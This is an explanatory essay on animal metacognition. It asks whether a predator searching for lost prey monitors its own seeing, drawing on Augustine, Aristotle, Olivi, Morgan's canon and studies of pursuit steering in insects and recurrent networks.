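# Does hunting behaviour show that an animal monitors its own perceptions?

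## What a hunter does when it loses its prey, and what "monitoring" could mean

A predator that hunts by sight will sometimes lose sight of its prey. What it does next bears on whether an animal registers its own seeing and not seeing, or only keeps track of the thing it is after. Philosophers have argued over versions of this question since late antiquity. In recent decades comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species, have studied it in the laboratory under the name "animal metacognition". Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, trace the word "metacognition" to the psychologist John Flavell and give its usual definition, "cognition about cognition".

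Suppose a fox is stalking a vole through rough grass. The vole bolts behind a fallen log. The fox stops, turns its head towards one end of the log and then the other, walks all the way round it, stands for a while, and leaves. Foxes also hunt by ear and nose, but it helps to leave those senses out and ask only about sight. Each change of gaze, heading or search area in the scene is a reorientation, and an observer with binoculars could record every one. The observer could then describe the fox in at least four ways, each stronger than the last:

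1. The fox tracks the vole.
2. Something in the fox responds to the loss of the signal.
3. The fox represents that it does not see the vole.
4. The fox is aware of itself as a subject whose view is limited.

Anyone who accepts a later description will normally accept the earlier ones too, so the disagreement is about where to stop.

Tracking alone could explain much of what a fox does when a vole disappears behind a log. The fox may still hold an estimate of where the vole is, and that estimate may keep moving towards the far end of the log. The fox turns its head to where the vole should come out, and walks round to where the estimate puts it. Once the estimate has faded, or spread over half the field, nothing keeps the fox at the log. An animal may not even need a unified view of the scene to aim at prey. The philosopher DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, describes an experiment on frogs,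 which use one visual pathway to snap at moving prey and another to steer round barriers. Surgical rewiring reversed left and right for prey, but the frog could still tell left from right when it walked round objects. This is a single experiment, and a fox's brain is very different from a frog's, but the result is a warning against reading too much into a well-aimed lunge.

If something in the fox responds to the loss of the signal, the fox has an additional part with a different input. This part would respond to the state of the fox's vision, meaning whether the signal from the vole is strong, weak or gone. When the signal drops out, it would make the fox stop and turn its head. A smoke alarm has a similar part that makes it chirp when its battery runs low, whether or not there is smoke.

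To claim that the fox *represents* that it does not see the vole is to say what a state in the fox's head is about. One way to tell what a state is about is to ask when it would be mistaken. Suppose the vole has slipped down a hole in the bank. A state that places the vole behind the log is now mistaken, but a state that represents the fox as not seeing the vole is still correct. The second state would be mistaken if, for instance, the fox did see the vole's tail sticking out but took itself not to. The signal-loss response is harder to classify, because a theorist could read it as being about the fox's vision, about the vole ("gone"), or about nothing at all. Much of the later argument depends on which reading is chosen.

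Awareness of itself as a subject with a limited view would require still more of the fox. It would have to grasp that it is the one who saw the vole a moment ago, that it now sees from this side of the log, and that its own position hides the vole from it. Walking round the log does not show that the fox grasps this, because the walk requires only that it keep track of where its body is in relation to the log. DeGrazia calls this more modest ability bodily agential self-awareness, which is an awareness of one's body as distinct from its surroundings and under one's control. DeGrazia's example is a dog that runs out through the dog door to fetch a bone it left in the yard. The dog has to place itself on a mental map and recognise that it can act, but it does not have to think about its own seeing or remembering. DeGrazia argues separately, however, that having conscious memories and intentions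 involves some awareness of them.

### The terms

A *first-order representation*, such as the fox's estimate that the vole is behind the log, is a state that represents something in the world. A *higher-order representation*, or metarepresentation, is a state that represents another mental state. The fox would have one if it represented its own failure to see the vole. DeGrazia illustrates the difference with a newborn baby. If a newborn can feel pain before it has any notion of itself, it feels something that hurts without being aware *that* it is in pain. Subias and colleagues report the same point from the psychologist Josef Perner, who holds that the biggest obstacle to finding metacognition in behaviour is distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. The fox at the log is certainly in a state of not seeing the vole, but it may not know that it is.

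*Monitoring* is any process that takes the output or quality of another process as its input. In the scene, the part of the fox that reacts when the visual signal drops out would be monitoring the fox's vision. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include the smoke alarm's low-battery circuit, and some theorists require more. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, whose 1992 account appears in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metacognition, divided cognitive processes into an object level and a meta level, which contains a working model of the object level. In their account, monitoring is the (upward) flow of feedback to the meta level, and control is the flow of commands back down. A fox that worked this way would see and track prey at the object level, while its meta level kept a running model of how those processes were going. A switch that only reacts to the loss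 of the visual signal has no such model. Theorists disagree about whether monitoring must represent the process it monitors.

*Metacognition* is cognition about one's own cognition, used to assess or steer it. The fox would show it by going back to a gap under the log because its first look there had been too brief to be conclusive. Subias and colleagues separate two forms. Declarative metacognition involves using concepts to attribute mental states to oneself. *Procedural metacognition* does not require concepts of mental states and works through feelings, such as a feeling of uncertainty. The fox might go back to the gap because something about the first look felt unsatisfactory, without having any thought about the look itself. The philosopher Joëlle Proust, a leading defender of the procedural kind, holds that metarepresentation requires concepts, including a concept of oneself (Proust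 2019). She prefers to define metacognition by what it does, as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. Other philosophers doubt that anything short of metarepresentation counts as metacognition.

*Reflective self-awareness* is awareness of one's mental states as one's own, with those states available for thought. A fox with this could consider its blocked view as *its* view, compare it with its earlier view, and draw conclusions from the difference. The word "self-awareness" alone is too vague here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* lists meanings that range from keeping track of how one's actions change what one senses, which is probably very common among animals, to thinking of oneself as a character in a life story, which may be unique to humans.

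### Why a purpose is not yet self-monitoring

The fox is plainly after something. Psychologists call behaviour purposive when it aims at a goal and the animal adjusts it to get there. Purposive behaviour doesn't have to involve self-monitoring. An old paper about machines shows how something can correct its course without checking on itself.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly running has no such final condition. The torpedo can home by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error between it and its goal controls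 what it does next and keeps it from overshooting. Animals can do better than simple homing; a cat, on their account, runs to where the mouse is going to be.

The error that steers the torpedo is a relation between the pursuer and the target, and it does not measure how well the torpedo's sensor is working. If the target passes out of range, a torpedo that can only shrink an error no longer has one to shrink. An engineer could add a circuit that reads the strength of the sensor's signal, locks the rudder into a circle when the signal drops out, and cuts the motor after ten minutes. Seen from above, the torpedo's track would look rather like the fox's path round the log. By the generous definition, the new circuit monitors the sensor. But it is much less obvious that either the torpedo or the fox represents itself as having lost its target, and the fact that both behave purposively throughout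 does not settle the question.

Goals complicate this. Catching the vole is a goal about the world, but the fox at the log might instead want to get the vole back in view or find out where it went. Progress towards an informational goal like this is a change in what the fox sees or knows. Does an animal that pursues such a goal have to represent its own seeing and knowing? According to Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, an overview of the experimental debate, both Proust and the sceptics Peter Carruthers and David Williams accept that thinking agents pursue informational goals and can reliably monitor them. They disagree about what to call this when the agent doesn't represent its own mental states as mental states. Proust calls it procedural metacognition, while Carruthers and Williams consider it first-order.

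Pausing raises a similar problem. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who held in 1932 that behaviour is thoroughly purposive and cognitive, watched rats stop in mazes as if trying out the alternatives in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern neural recordings support the idea that rats simulate different courses of action. This is richer cognition than anything in the torpedo, but the rat is simulating the maze, not its own perceptions. A fox standing still beside a log may likewise be comparing routes round it. Its stillness would then be evidence that it was planning, but not that it had noticed anything about its own eyesight.

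### Morgan's canon

When several descriptions fit the same behaviour, comparative psychologists have traditionally applied a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* in 1894. Under this rule, nobody should attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan had in mind cases like the dog that learns to open a latched gate. Admirers credited such dogs with understanding latches, when trial and error and a lucky first success would be enough to explain the behaviour. Morgan was uneasy about the word "faculty", so he offered a second version that referred to higher and lower psychological processes. He also added, though people often forget it, that the rule does not exclude the higher interpretation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

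Morgan's canon favours tracking over the three stronger descriptions of the fox as long as tracking can account for what the fox does. Metacognition researchers use the canon this way. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* quotes the psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote, who put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that an animal uses a representation of a representation. The "lower" explanation that competes with metacognition has changed, however. Beran recalls that in 2009 the main rival was associative learning, the gradual strengthening of links between cues, actions and rewards. By 2019 most researchers in the debate accepted that association alone could not explain many of the results, and the rival had become flexible first-order decision-making.

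The known weakness of Morgan's canon is that the "lower" explanation is not always the simpler one. Morgan did not treat the canon as a special case of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, though many people do. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than long ages of erosion, but it would be wrong. Morgan also conceded that it often seems simpler to explain an animal's behaviour by reason, as one would a neighbour's.

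Explaining the fox's behaviour by lower processes alone might require four learned habits, for stopping, scanning the ends of the log, circling and giving up, each with its own history of rewards. A single state that represented the vole as out of sight might drive all four behaviours. Which account is simpler depends on whether one counts rules or levels of processing. Fitzpatrick adds that an associative explanation can require more assumptions about the animal's past experience. One can also count evolutionary changes. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, one ability inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer changes than two separate mechanisms, even when the shared ability is the "higher" one. This argument is weaker for foxes, which are much more distant relatives of humans.

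So the canon needs support other than simplicity. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find it in Morgan's background assumptions that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If tracking gets the fox everything it needs at the log, its behaviour there doesn't show what advantage an extra faculty would have brought. Many philosophers think this argument is fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober disagree, but their main aim is to show where it fits in Morgan's larger framework, not to defend it or the canon. The assumptions are open to question.

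Fitzpatrick would drop the canon altogether. He points out that people sometimes use it to conclude that the lower process is at work, and sometimes only to hold back from accepting the higher one. Someone watching the fox would conclude on the first use that it merely tracks, and on the second only that nobody has yet shown it does more. Fitzpatrick thinks both uses are lopsided, since a researcher can underrate an animal as easily as overrate it. He would replace the canon with what he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should endorse an explanation, high or low, only if the evidence gives some reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The scene at the log, on its own, gives little reason to prefer any of them.

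### Why it matters

People's views about what animals are owed depend partly on what they think goes on in animals' minds, and courts have begun to hear the evidence. In 2013 lawyers petitioned a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a shed. They based the case partly on research into chimpanzee cognition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. Self-monitoring matters here because, on some theories of consciousness, a state is conscious only if the creature has a higher-order thought about it. On those theories, an animal incapable of such thoughts would feel nothing, which critics treat as a reason to reject them. DeGrazia sees a looser connection between self-monitoring and what animals are owed. In his view, awareness of its own mental states helps an animal pursue its goals and get on with others, so it has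 an interest in keeping that awareness, but any creature that can suffer already has an interest in how its life feels.

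## Augustine's argument that looking requires perceiving that one does not see

In the late fourth century Augustine, later bishop of Hippo in North Africa, argued that an animal cannot look for something unless it perceives that it does not yet see that thing. If he was right, the fox at the log perceives that it does not see the vole, and tracking alone cannot explain its search.

Augustine's argument takes up only a few lines in book 2 of *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice of the Will*), a dialogue in which he and his friend Evodius try to prove that God exists. They discuss animals mainly as a step in that proof. They start with bodies, which merely exist, then move up to animals, which also live and sense, and to human beings, who also understand. They hope to end with something higher than human reason.

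### The inner sense and the eye

Evodius introduces the faculty on which the argument depends. Sight has colour as its own object and hearing has sound, while sight and touch share shape. None of the five senses can work out which objects belong to which sense, so Evodius thinks that a further, internal faculty must do it. Augustine asks whether this faculty is reason. Evodius doubts it, because animals plainly have the faculty too. He says that a beast sees by one power and pursues or avoids what it sees by another. All five senses convey their perceptions to this second power, which the two men agree to call the *inner sense*.

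Augustine then claims that the inner sense perceives the senses themselves as well as what they deliver. His example is a beast opening its eye:

1. A beast opens its eye, or turns it, to look at what it wants to see.
2. It could not do so unless it perceived, while the eye was closed or pointing elsewhere, that it was not seeing the thing.
3. If it perceives that it does not see, it must also perceive that it sees when it does. Once it sees the thing, it no longer moves its eye out of the desire that moved it before.
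4. No outer sense perceives its own activity.

So an inner sense must perceive both the seeing and the not seeing.

The Latin of step 2 contains the word *id* ("it"), which refers to the thing the beast is after. The beast perceives that it does not see that thing, so the argument applies even when its eyes are open. For example, it covers a fox that sees the log, the grass and its own paws but not the vole.

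Augustine defends step 4 by going through the senses. Sight perceives colour, and seeing has no colour. Nobody hears their own hearing or smells their own smelling. He also asks Evodius to distinguish colour, seeing colour, and having a sense that could see colour if any were present. An animal with its eyes shut has the sense but is not seeing. The eyes perceive only the colour, so Augustine asks how Evodius detects the other two. Evodius admits, "I only know that a means exists; I know nothing more."

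Later in the dialogue Evodius ranks the inner sense above the outer ones because it judges them. When the eye falls short, the inner sense demands what is missing, as a master would from a servant, and prompts the animal to open the eye. Augustine adds that the inner sense judges whether hearing is attentive enough. The inner sense therefore receives reports from the outer senses and sends commands back, much as in Nelson and Narens's model of monitoring and control sixteen centuries later.

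### For moving, not for knowing

Augustine holds that a beast perceives that it perceives, but only in the way it needs in order to move. He says it does not *know* that it perceives, because knowing requires reason, which beasts lack. For example, they do not know that ears cannot perceive light or that eyes cannot perceive sound.

Evodius is not convinced, and asks whether animals might pick this up through the inner sense, which Augustine has just said they have. Augustine replies with a harder question, whether a beast can distinguish the colour, the sense in its eye, the inner sense in its soul, and the reason that defines and counts them all. Evodius agrees that it certainly cannot, and the conversation moves on.

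That reply doesn't remove the doubt, because an animal might be unable to tell those four things apart and still register which of its senses is failing. Augustine's own argument seems to require that the animal register this. A beast that perceived only that it was missing something would have no reason to open its eyes rather than prick up its ears. To send the right command, the inner sense must respond differently to a failure of sight than to a failure of hearing, whether or not the animal could ever know that they differ.

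The limit also makes it unclear how strong the conclusion is. "Perceives that it does not see" seems to describe a higher-order representation, but "only for moving" fits better with a switch that responds when the visual signal stops. Augustine did not need to choose between them, since either would put the inner sense above the eye and below reason.

### Wanting the vole and wanting to see it

Nobody disputes that animals open and turn their eyes, but the words "what it wants to see" raise a difficulty. If the fox simply wants the vole, a fairly simple mechanism could turn its head, keeping its eyes moving as long as the want is active and no vole signal is coming from them. The missing signal has to have an effect inside the fox, but nothing in the fox has to perceive that the signal is missing. Similarly, when a car radio is scanning, the tuner runs along the dial until it reaches a strong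 station, and nobody supposes that the radio perceives its failure to receive one.

Suppose instead that the fox wants to *see* the vole. For this want to guide its eyes, something in the fox must register whether it is seeing the vole. But then step 1 already assumes that the fox has a goal about its own sight, which is a large part of what Augustine meant to prove. A modern form of the objection, covered later with the theories of metacognition, is that the animal acts from a questioning attitude about where the vole is, not from a view of its own seeing.

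The radio monitors its receiver in the broad sense, because signal strength is an input to the tuner. Augustine's argument is defensible if "perceives" means only this. Does a searching animal need any stronger kind of monitoring?

The medieval Franciscan Peter John Olivi (1248–98) copied Augustine's passage into his own work with approval and added an argument about control. According to Juhana Toivanen's 2009 dissertation, *Animal Consciousness*, Olivi reasoned that desire moves an animal's limbs and senses in different directions but cannot perceive anything, so it needs a judging power alongside it to inform it of what the senses are doing. Olivi assigned this role to the common sense, the faculty in which medieval philosophers thought the five senses come together.

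Toivanen uses the example of a bird to explain what the extra perception contributes. The bird wants a worm, but its eyes are shut. Medieval philosophers commonly held that a desire must have an object, so the bird must be imagining a worm. If it were conscious only of the worm, nothing would prompt it to open its eyes, because in a sense it would already have its worm. It has to be conscious of the worm *as imagined* and not as seen. Suppose it then opens its eyes and sees a dog. Unless it is conscious of the dog as seen and the worm as imagined, it has no reason to look elsewhere.

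This defends step 2 better than Augustine does, because it shows that a hunter can lack the signal and still have a representation of its prey. When the hunter remembers or imagines the prey, something has to stop it from treating that representation as a sighting. But a fairly simple mechanism could do this. The brain could represent the worm the bird wants and the dog it sees in different places, and the mechanism that moves the eyes could compare the two. The difference between imagining and seeing would then affect what the bird does without the bird representing that it is imagining or seeing. Olivi, as Toivanen reads him, requires only a little more than this. On that reading, the bird pays no attention to its own seeing, and its awareness of seeing is only part of how the dog appears to it. The remaining disagreement is about whether the bird must also be aware of a difference that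 correctly guides its behaviour.

Toivanen finds further support in Olivi's remark that when we close one eye, we perceive that seeing has stopped in that eye and continues in the other. The object is still in view, so if perception made us aware only of objects, closing an eye should make no difference. But closing one eye also narrows the field of view and flattens depth, which weakens the argument because the scene itself looks different.

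Augustine's later work complicates his claim that beasts could not move towards or away from things unless they perceived that they perceived. *Dusza zmysłowa, pamięć i zwierzęta w dojrzałej teorii percepcji świętego Augustyna* (Wierciński, 2025), a Polish study of perception and memory in the mature Augustine, discusses a passage of *De Trinitate* (*On the Trinity*) about absent-minded people. Walkers whose minds are elsewhere cannot say which way they came. Augustine argues that they must still have seen the path, or they would have stopped or groped their way along. He admits to having read whole pages without knowing what he had read. Sight guides the walkers well even though they barely notice that they are seeing, if they notice at all.

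Augustine says the walkers fail to remember what they saw because the will was busy elsewhere and did not join memory to the sense. This does not amount to a retraction, since an inner sense could still have perceived their seeing just enough to keep them on the path. If it did, that perception need not have been conscious in any ordinary way. Nawar (2021), in *Augustine on Active Perception, Awareness, and Representation*, argues more generally that Augustine does not straightforwardly make conscious awareness part of perceiving. An inner sense that can work unnoticed is also much harder to distinguish from a well-placed switch.

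### Why the search stops

Augustine's step from perceiving that one does not see to perceiving that one sees rests on a change in behaviour. The eye searches until the thing comes into view, and then the search stops. His wording allows for the eye to keep moving after that. A fox that has found a vole still moves its eyes to follow it, but no longer from a desire to find it.

Even so, a search can end because what the animal sees now matches what it is looking for. The radio stops at a strong station without perceiving that it is receiving one. A mechanism that registers an absence doesn't need a second state to register a presence. A car's fuel light comes on when the tank is low, but when the light is off, the tank may be full or the bulb may have blown. An animal could likewise have a signal for "not in view" that switches off when the prey appears. This signal would explain why the animal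 searches and why it stops, without the animal ever perceiving that it sees.

### Can sight perceive itself?

About seven centuries before Augustine, Aristotle considered whether we perceive our own seeing through a separate sense, and rejected the idea. Trubowitz (2025), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness*, discusses the short passage in *De anima* (*On the Soul*) where Aristotle gives two reasons. First, a sense that perceived our seeing would also have to perceive the colour we see, but only sight perceives colour. Second, if we need another sense to perceive our seeing, we would need a third to perceive that one, and so on. Either the series never ends or some sense perceives itself, and if one can, we might as well accept that sight does.

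Augustine can stop the series because he requires the beast to perceive its seeing, but not to perceive that perception in turn. When he asks whether the inner sense perceives itself, he calls the matter less clear and is willing to leave it aside, so the inner sense can apparently work without anything perceiving it. But if an unperceived inner sense can move the animal, an unperceived eye might do so too, and the argument needs some further reason to treat them differently.

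Aristotle also knew the difficulty Augustine relies on, that seeing has no colour for sight to perceive. Part of his answer is that we perceive by sight in more than one way. We see nothing in the dark, yet we can tell by sight that it is dark. On Trubowitz's reading, perceiving that it is dark is perceiving that one does not see, and this requires only the eyes. That would explain how the beast in a dark den perceives that it does not see. The fox at the log is a harder case because it sees many things, and the absence of a vole is not a kind of darkness.

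Interpreters of Aristotle have mostly taken perceiving that one perceives to be some awareness of one's own mind. Trubowitz describes three influential versions of this view. Thomas Johansen reads Aristotle as describing an inner sense that perceives mental states, Victor Caston as describing mental states with a felt quality that makes us aware of them, and Aryeh Kosman as describing a consciousness that becomes its own object. Trubowitz rejects their shared assumption. On Trubowitz's reading, "seeing" in this passage happens in the eye when it takes on the colour of an object, and it can escape our notice. Aristotle observes that people miss things right in front of them when they are deep in thought, frightened or hearing a loud noise. On this reading, to perceive that we see is to notice, by using our eyes, that an external object is apparent to us.

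Trubowitz's example is a person who sees a distant figure and, aware of not seeing it clearly, says only that it appears to be a man. The person blinks, looks again and decides that it is one. On this reading, the person has found out something about the world, namely that a man is there and visible from here, although reorienting to get a better view looks like a clear case of checking one's own perception.

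If the same holds for the fox, "the fox perceives that it sees the vole" means that the fox perceives a relation between a vole and a pair of eyes, which requires no representation of its own mind. Trubowitz notes that Aristotle allows animals without reason to discern how things are through their senses, so this reading can apply to animals. The interpretation is disputed, and Trubowitz concedes that nearly every word of the passage is controversial. Aristotle's work on sleep also counts against this reading, since he writes there that we perceive our seeing by a part common to all the sense organs.

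Another way to do without a separate sense is to make the awareness part of the seeing itself. Brower-Toland, in *Olivi on Consciousness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that Olivi held such a view of the human mind, on which a conscious act includes an awareness of itself without a second act to observe it. Toivanen reads Olivi differently on the senses, where he takes him to say that the common sense perceives an act of seeing by a separate act of its own. On the intellect, he finds Olivi arguing both sides and only slightly preferring separate acts, mainly on Augustine's authority. If an act can include awareness of itself, step 4 fails, but the fox's seeing would still include some awareness of itself without any inner sense. This view has more trouble explaining how the fox could perceive that it does not see, because an act that isn't taking place can't include an awareness of anything.

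### From the eye to the whole animal

The Stoics had already argued that animals perceive themselves, but they based the argument on how animals use their bodies rather than on sight. In *On Instinct in Animals*, a letter from the first century, Seneca points out that animals use their bodies from birth with the ease of a craftsman handling tools. He concludes that they must have some perception of their own constitution, meaning roughly how they are put together.

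Seneca answers two objections. The first is that animals move correctly only because moving wrongly hurts. He replies that a tortoise on its back is in no pain but struggles until it is on its feet again, and that a toddler who falls and cries keeps trying to stand. The second is that the Stoic definition of a constitution is too subtle for most Roman citizens, let alone a calf. He replies that the animal understands its constitution but not the definition, and understands its constitution only "confusedly, cursorily, and darkly". Augustine's distinction between perceiving for moving and perceiving for knowing has a similar purpose, since both men want to credit animals with a perception of themselves without crediting them with philosophical understanding.

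The tortoise is a good answer to the objection about pain, but a weak argument for self-perception, because a reflex driven by the organs of balance would also turn it over. Seneca also admires spiders, whose webs are all equally fine because nature supplied the skill and nobody taught it. This weakens his comparison to craftsmen. A carpenter has presumably noticed a good deal about chisels while learning to use one, but a skill that is complete and identical in every spider need not depend on the spider noticing anything. Seneca's argument is also about bodies, and a fox could sense very well where its legs are without perceiving whether it is seeing.

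Olivi took the idea further. Toivanen reports Olivi's example of a dog that puts its paw in the way of a blow to protect its head. The dog does this before anything hurts, so it seems to value its head above its paw. Olivi also considers a sheep that sees a wolf. He argues that hostility is a relation, since the wolf is not hostile to a bear as it is to the sheep. To perceive the wolf as hostile to itself, the sheep must therefore grasp the wolf, the hostility, and itself as the one threatened. But a sheep only ever has to run to save itself, so an alarm that means "danger, run" will work even if no part of it represents the sheep.

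Olivi was cautious about how far animals can reflect on their own minds. He wrote that the common sense does so "incompletely". Toivanen takes this to mean that an animal can be aware of its seeing or imagining while it is happening, but cannot consider its own mind apart from such an act. Toivanen also admits that Olivi's remarks conflict and that Olivi probably never settled on one view.

Toivanen (2013), in *Perceptual Self-Awareness in Seneca, Augustine, and Olivi*, argues that all three men thought an animal must perceive its body, the functions of its parts, and itself as a living being in order to survive. It is uncertain whether they influenced one another directly. In *Self-Awareness and Perception in Augustinian Epistemology* (2016), by contrast, Silva argues that for Augustine only the human mind is open to itself, and the self-awareness of other animals amounts to awareness of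 the state of their sense organs.

The main evidence for the richer reading comes just after the lines about the eye. Augustine argues that every living thing flees death, and death is the opposite of life, so the life in an animal must perceive itself. But he introduces this argument as less clear than the rest and tells Evodius to drop it if it is not plain, because he wants to build only on proofs that are certain. The inference is also shaky, because a moth can flee a bat without having any notion of being alive.

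Klozar, in *Augustine's Self-Knowledge in Animals*, takes a position between the two. Klozar thinks the texts favour Silva, but adds that in *De Trinitate* Augustine allows that animals sense themselves and others as alive by a kind of natural agreement. They do not sense themselves as the subjects of what they do. Klozar compares them to a dreamer who doesn't realise it is a dream. The dreamer runs, hides and reaches for things out of fear, love or habit, but never considers who is doing so.

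Silva's modest reading is nearly sufficient for the argument about looking. An animal with its eyes shut needs only to register that they are shut, which is a fact about a sense organ. The fox at the log needs slightly more, because its eyes are open, healthy and pointing the right way, but it does not see a vole. To register that, it must compare what it sees with what it is looking for. It does not have to sense that it is alive, or that the eyes are its own.

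## How animals chase moving prey: feedback, prediction and correction for their own movement

A hunter chasing prey turns and re-aims many times. Some of the most detailed measurements of this steering come from flies, dragonflies and fish, which researchers can film with cameras fast enough to catch each turn. Much of the steering needs no information about the animal's own seeing. But one part of it, the correction for the animal's own movement, looks more like self-monitoring than anything in the torpedo.

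### Steering by the line of sight

The simplest way to chase something is to head straight for it, which engineers call pure pursuit, but a hunter that does this ends up trailing behind fast prey. It is quicker to head for a point in front of the prey. The hunter can do this without knowing the prey's distance or speed, which a small insect cannot easily judge, by steering so that the prey's compass bearing stays the same as it gets closer. Sailors use the same principle to recognise that they are going to collide with another ship.

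Proportional navigation, the basis of guidance in most modern missiles, does this with a single measurement. Engineers call the line from pursuer to target the line of sight, and they measure how fast it rotates against a fixed background. The pursuer turns in the same direction, at that rate multiplied by a constant:

*turning rate now = N × rotation rate of the line of sight a moment ago*

The "moment ago" is the delay between light reaching the eye and the body starting to turn. If N is 3 and the line of sight rotates left at 10 degrees a second, the pursuer turns left at 30 degrees a second. Its new heading points further ahead of the target, so the line rotates more slowly, perhaps at 4 degrees a second, and the pursuer slows its turn to 12 degrees a second. Once the line stops rotating, the pursuer goes straight, and the two will meet as long as the gap is closing. If the prey swerves,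 the line starts to rotate again and the pursuer resumes turning.

An observer would see the pursuer reorient every time the prey swerved, but no term in the formula refers to a perception. The "line of sight" is only a line between two bodies, and a radar-guided missile has one too. Like the torpedo's error, the rotation rate does not measure how well the sensor is working. If the prey vanished, a pursuer that treated the missing rate as zero would keep going straight.

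*Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) tests whether two small predatory flies steer this way. The robber fly *Holcocephala fusca*, about 6 mm long, takes prey against the open sky. The killer fly *Coenosia attenuata*, about 4 mm long, hunts among foliage at much closer range. The researchers used a motor-driven fishing line to pull a bead past each fly. They filmed the attacks with two synchronised cameras at 1,000 frames a second and reconstructed the paths of fly and bead in three dimensions. For less predictable targets, they dangled a bead from a stick in front of the robber flies and released live fruit flies near the killer flies. They then estimated the N and the delay that best matched each species' turns, and simulated flights that began at the real fly's starting point, matched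 its speed and steered only by the rule.

| | Robber fly | Killer fly |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting N | about 3 | about 1.5 |
| Delay | about 28 ms | about 18 ms |
| Variation in turning explained, straight targets | 23% (109 flights) | 65% (59 flights) |
| Variation in turning explained, erratic targets | 59% (17 flights) | 57% (8 flights) |
| Average gap between simulated and real path, straight targets | 5.8 mm | 3.9 mm |
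| Average gap between simulated and real path, erratic targets | 8.5 mm | 8.3 mm |

Pure pursuit explained no more than 4% of the variation in any of these conditions. The 23% figure is probably low because of how the turning was measured. A distant bead moving in a straight line hardly rotates the robber fly's line of sight, so small tracking errors can hide the pattern. The evidence that the killer fly uses proportional navigation is less clear. With erratic targets, a rule that turned the fly exactly as fast as its line of sight, keeping the target at a fixed angle to its heading, explained 54% of the variation, almost as much as proportional navigation did. Fabian and colleagues rejected this rule because the flies didn't turn in proportion to how far the target was from any fixed angle.

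The two values of N fit how the flies hunt. An N of about 3 gets a pursuer to a steadily moving target with the least steering effort. Killer flies start so close to their prey that the line of sight rotates about ten times as fast as it does for robber flies. In simulations, a killer fly with the robber fly's N and delay overcorrected and took a longer path.

Other flies chase differently. Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, found that proportional navigation contributed almost nothing when male blowflies chased a dummy. Robber flies can also change course while their prey holds a steady one, simply because they have got close enough. Wardill, Fabian and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Interception Strategy in a Miniature Robber Fly with Extreme Visual Acuity*, reported that in 22 of 63 attacks on a steadily moving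 bead, the fly gave up a nearly perfect head-on course, curved round and caught the bead while flying backwards. This took an extra 132 milliseconds on average. The fly changed course once it was within about 29 cm of the bead, when it also brought its speed close to the bead's.

Fabian and colleagues analysed only flights that ended in contact. They left out the roughly four in ten attacks that the flies abandoned, because they couldn't tell when a fly had switched from intercepting to avoiding. The good fit therefore applies to successful chases and doesn't explain how a fly gives up.

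### Forecasting the prey

Proportional navigation puts a fly on a nearly optimal course without predicting where its prey will be. But some hunters do predict where prey will be while it is hidden, such as when it passes behind a twig.

In *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) recorded from CSTMD1, a dragonfly neuron that responds to small moving targets. A small black square moved across a screen for one second, then another square appeared briefly at one of 100 positions. The researchers compared the neuron's response to the later square with its response when no square had come before. The response was more than 50% stronger when the later square appeared just ahead of where the first had stopped, and up to 50% weaker when it appeared in surrounding areas.

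When the screen stayed empty for 300 milliseconds between the two squares, the sensitive region spread forward to about where the first square would have been by then. It also grew broader, as expected of an estimate that was becoming less certain. The effect could also pass from one side of the brain to the other. If the first square had been moving towards the midline in one eye's view, sensitivity rose ahead of it in the other eye's view, which the square had never entered.

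This is a first-order representation of the prey, and it would be wrong if the prey had turned around behind the twig. The dragonfly need not register that the prey has disappeared, because the process that raises its sensitivity ahead of a visible target could continue for a few hundred milliseconds after the target has gone.

Predictive pursuit can also emerge from training. Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, trained artificial networks whose units feed back into one another, so earlier inputs affect later outputs. Each network received the starting positions of a pursuer and a target, then the target's velocity at every step, and had to produce the pursuer's velocity. Most targets wandered around a simulated arena one metre square. The rest took a habitual route, heading for the opposite wall and then turning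 along it. The training rewarded only how close the pursuer was to the target at the end.

The networks learned to take shortcuts to intercept the target. On the habitual routes they finished a median of 1.8 cm from it, against 7.7 cm for a comparison pursuer that moved at the same speed but always headed for the target's current position. On the wandering routes the difference was small, 5.4 cm against 6.2 cm. When the researchers instead rewarded closeness throughout the chase, the networks mostly followed the target. Networks with fewer independent dimensions in their connections also followed rather than anticipated, although they caught the target nearly as well. Catching prey is therefore weak evidence that a hunter is predicting anything.

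In another version, a target that left through one wall came back in through the opposite one. The networks sent the pursuer to the wall where the target would reappear, and it waited there. Mice trained on a similar task did the same. Because a network with no eyes produced this behaviour from a learned route, waiting at an empty edge does not by itself show that a mouse is aware that its prey is out of sight.

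Redman and colleagues also trained networks with part of the velocity signal missing. With half of it gone, the pursuer still got to within about 10 cm of wandering targets. The researchers replaced the missing values with zeros, which a stationary target would also have produced, so nothing in the input marked these values as missing. A network might have learned to discount a sudden zero in the middle of a run, which would be a crude response to missing information, but its success in the chase doesn't show whether it did.

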